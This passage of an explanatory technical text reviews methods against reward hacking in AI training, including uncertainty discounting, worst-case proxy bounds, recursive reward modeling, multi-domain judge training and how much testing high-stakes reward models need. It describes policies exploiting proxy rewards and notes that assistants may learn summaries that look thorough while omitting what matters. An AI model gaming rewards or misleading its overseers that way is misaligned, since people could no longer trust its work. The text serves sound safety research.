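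How much the members of an ensemble have in common depends on how the developer builds it. Asghari and colleagues used several small networks on top of one large language model, which takes little compute. But these networks share the same pretraining, so their disagreement can't reveal errors that come from the pretraining's random seed. Separately trained models take more compute, and their scores need adjusting before they can be compared, since each model's scores on a prompt can include a different arbitrary constant. Subtracting each model's average score over several responses to the prompt would remove that constant.

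Liu and colleagues found ensembles less helpful than Eisenstein and colleagues did. In a language experiment with a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter model in place of the true reward, an ensemble gave only a limited improvement over the reference policy.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines disagreement between models with disagreement between annotators. An agent picks the action with the highest adjusted value:

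adjusted value = average estimated value / ( 1 + λ(α · model disagreement + β · annotator disagreement) )

Here λ sets the overall strength of the discount, and α and β set the weight on each kind of disagreement. Suppose an uncertain action has an estimated value of 8 and a denominator of 4, and a certain action has a value of 3 and a denominator of 1. Their adjusted values are 2 and 3, so the agent picks the certain action.

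Singha tested this in grid worlds where trap squares gave a high proxy reward but were bad for the true goal. On the largest grid, the discount reduced visits to traps by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274 over the last 100 episodes. Another table in the paper gives 10 visits for the same method, grid size and stage of training, so the percentage is more informative than the counts. On the smallest grid, which has one trap, the agent learned to avoid it almost completely. Discounting by model disagreement alone left about 4 visits, and discounting by annotator disagreement alone left about 9, compared with 16 for an ordinary agent. The true return rose from −19.8 to −4.0 but was still negative, so the agent had mostly learned what to avoid.

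The method assumes that reward errors are larger where disagreement is larger, and the experiment made this true by design. All three annotators were programs. One gave steady, sensible scores, one rated the traps as mildly attractive, and one scored them erratically, so they were bound to disagree about the traps. If all three had rated the traps as equally attractive, their scores would have given no warning. Singha accepts that models can wrongly agree about a deceptive reward, so he uses annotators as a second source of doubt, but annotators can also all make the same mistake.

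Dividing by uncertainty also works badly for negative values. If an uncertain action has an estimated value of −8 and a denominator of 4, its adjusted value is −2. An action whose value is known to be −3 then looks worse, so the agent picks the action that may be far more harmful. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty, as in the pessimistic scores above, avoids this problem because it lowers negative values too. Singha rejects subtraction because it can push scores below zero and destabilize learning, but a score below zero seems appropriate for an action that might be catastrophic.

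### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Liu and colleagues avoid relying on disagreement. They assume only that the proxy has a known correlation r with the true reward under the reference policy, as in *Correlated Proxies*, and they train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that fits this assumption. With both gains again in standard deviations under the reference policy, they prove that

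true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √( χ² − (proxy gain)² )

where χ² measures how far the policy's behavior has moved from the reference policy's. The next table compares this with the earlier bound from *Correlated Proxies* for a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1.

| χ² | Guaranteed true gain, earlier bound | Guaranteed true gain, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
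| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 2.78 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

The new bound guarantees a larger improvement when the policy has gained as much proxy reward as possible for the distance it has moved. But for any positive proxy gain, the two bounds reach zero at the same point, where the square of the proxy gain equals (1 − r²)χ². So the new bound doesn't guarantee improvement for any additional policies, though it gives a better way to choose among those that both bounds cover.

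Across five tasks, including the language experiment, Liu and colleagues' policies did better than the earlier method's under the worst-case reward and remained competitive under the true reward. A variant of their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time and acceleration. It shows which feature weights would hurt the policy most, so a developer can see which part of the reward to check. The variant's advantage shrank when the true reward included a feature that the developer had left out.

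The guarantee again does not hold in situations the reference policy never enters. Some of the trained policies entered such situations. Liu and colleagues excluded those runs from their worst-case results and reported separately how often they occurred. This is reasonable because the worst case there has no limit, but it means the published worst cases leave out the least predictable behavior. Liu and colleagues also found that some of the earlier method's entries into these situations came from a badly trained estimate of how far the policy had moved, and that training the estimate longer made them less frequent.

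A developer also has to choose r without seeing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. A low value makes the policy very cautious, while one that is too high makes the guarantee false.

### Helping people judge

Collecting more comparisons or handling uncertainty better can't fix labels that are wrong because nobody could judge the outputs. Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling for this problem in 2018. The developer first trains AI assistants on tasks that people can judge, then has people use those assistants to judge harder tasks. The developer uses these judgments to train a reward model for the harder tasks, and a system trained with that reward model can help people judge even harder ones.

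One example is an AI system that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every comparison would take a person far too long, so AI assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. A plot summary is easier to judge than a novel, so the person can help train the assistant that writes the summaries.

Leike and colleagues proposed this as a research plan but didn't test it. The plan depends on people being able to divide a judgment into parts that are easier to check. Grammar can be checked separately, but a novel can have a clear plot, sound grammar and consistent characters and still be dull. A change to a power grid's software could also pass every separate check and still be dangerous because of how two parts interact.

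Errors may accumulate too. Assuming errors are independent, if a verdict requires five checks and each is right 98% of the time, all five are right about 90% of the time. With 25 checks, that falls to about 60%. People would catch some of these errors, but the assistants have been trained against reward models and may have learned to write summaries that look thorough while leaving out what matters.

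A simpler aid is to give raters written criteria, which replace the vague question of which response is better with narrower ones, such as whether a program handles an empty input. These criteria help only with faults that someone thought to write down and that a rater can see.

Generative reward models can apply such criteria in written critiques. Zhang and colleagues trained the mixed judge in *Beyond Length Scaling* by sampling several critiques of each preference pair, merging their criteria and dropping the rarest criteria. For questions with a correct answer, they used critiques that started from a worked solution. After the same reinforcement learning, this judge scored 3.7 points higher on preference and 2.3 points higher on correctness than one trained on ordinary critiques.

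Solving the problem first helps a judge only if it gets the right answer. If neither the judge nor its human trainers can answer a question, a wrong solution would make the critique more confident without making it more accurate. Zhang and colleagues also rewarded only the final verdict during reinforcement learning, so each training pair still needed a trustworthy label.

### Training one judge for several domains

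One reward model may not learn every domain well, even with good labels in each. *RM-OPD* (October 2026) studied this by training a 7-billion-parameter generative reward model on mathematics, code and safety together. Each update changes parameters that all three domains share, so an update that helps one domain can hurt another.

A two-parameter example shows how. Suppose the gradient of the loss is (1, 0) for mathematics and (−2, 1) for safety, and training gives each domain half the weight. For a small step, the decrease in the mathematics loss is proportional to

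½ × (1, 0)·(1, 0) + ½ × (1, 0)·(−2, 1) = ½ − 1 = −½

The result is negative, so the mathematics loss rises. The same calculation for safety gives ½ × 5 − ½ × 2 = 1½, so the safety loss falls by more than the mathematics loss rises, and the average of the two improves.

Accuracy on the original *RewardBench* followed this pattern as the researchers added domains:

| Training | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
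|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Mathematics | 68.9% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Mathematics and code | 68.0% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 82.2% | 92.6% | 93.8% |
| All three, using the *RM-OPD* method | 84.1% | 95.8% | 95.0% |

The method in the last row trains a separate specialist for each domain and then uses the three specialists to teach one general model. The general model writes a critique, and the specialist for that domain evaluates every token, or piece of a word. The training signal for a token is

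log( specialist's probability / general model's probability )

If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the general model gives it 0.3, the signal is +0.69, and training makes that token more likely. With probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, the signal is −1.39. Ordinary training instead gives the whole critique a single reward, based on its verdict.

Two changes improved the results. The first was balancing the domains, which raised accuracy by 3.4 points in code and 2.5 in safety. Before that, long mathematics critiques made up 63% of the training text, and safety critiques only 15%. The second was giving the specialists written criteria, such as checking for both harmful help and needless refusals, while the general model learned to judge without seeing them. This added 1.7 points on average, though some of the gain may come from longer reasoning, because the critiques also grew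 by about a quarter. Across 12 test sets from the three domains, the general model averaged 79.5%, slightly above the specialists' 79.1%.

Results outside those domains were modest. The model scored 61.0% on RM-Bench's chat comparisons with style held equal, compared with 59.4% before any of this training and 58.1% after ordinary mixed training. RM-Bench has 387 such comparisons, so the gain from 59.4% amounts to six of them. The new method scored 5.3 points higher than ordinary mixed training at picking the best of several pieces of creative writing, but 2.8 points lower on pairs of creative responses from the same benchmark.

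So the method reduces conflict between domains that a developer already knows how to teach, but there is little sign that it teaches general judgment. A new domain would need its own specialist trained on reliable labels, and a developer lacks those labels when people can't judge the work.

### How much testing high stakes require

A developer who uses a reward model to approve risky actions needs to know how often it will approve a dangerous one. Suppose testers draw outputs at random from the policy and count a failure whenever the reward model gives a dangerous output a passing score. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, so n tests without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n at 95% confidence.

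| Tests without a failure | Failure rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | Below about 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | Below about 1 in 100,000 |
| 30 million | Below about 1 in 10 million |

A system that passes all 3,000 of its tests could still have a failure rate just under 0.1%. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would fail nearly 100,000 times a day, and an agent that makes ten changes a year to a power grid would fail about once a century. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the failure would be.

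The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If testers write 300 scenarios and reword each one ten times, and the reward model treats all ten versions alike, the 3,000 results count as only 300 tests and support a failure rate below about 1%. The calculation also assumes that testers recognize every failure. If they miss half, 3,000 tests with no observed failures support a rate below 0.2%, not 0.1%. For long research reports or complex code, they could easily miss more than half.

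Choosing the best of many reward models makes a passing test result weaker evidence that the chosen model is reliable. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If a developer tries 20 such models independently, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Fixing each failure and running the same tests again also weakens the evidence, so the final model needs a new set of tests that nobody used to choose or improve it.

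Testing rare dangers on purpose is much more efficient than waiting for them to appear in a random sample. Suppose an emergency arises once in 10 million conversations, and testers construct 3,000 realistic examples of it. If the reward model handled them all correctly, its failures in that emergency would probably affect fewer than one conversation in 10 billion. Testers would need about 30 billion ordinary conversations to get the same assurance. But constructed tests work only for emergencies that someone has thought of, and only if the examples resemble the real ones.

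Further optimization also changes which outputs the reward model has to score. If at most 0.1% of a policy's outputs are failures, best-of-16 sampling can raise that share to at most 1.6%. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, so after each round of training, testers would have to sample outputs from the new policy and count the failures again.
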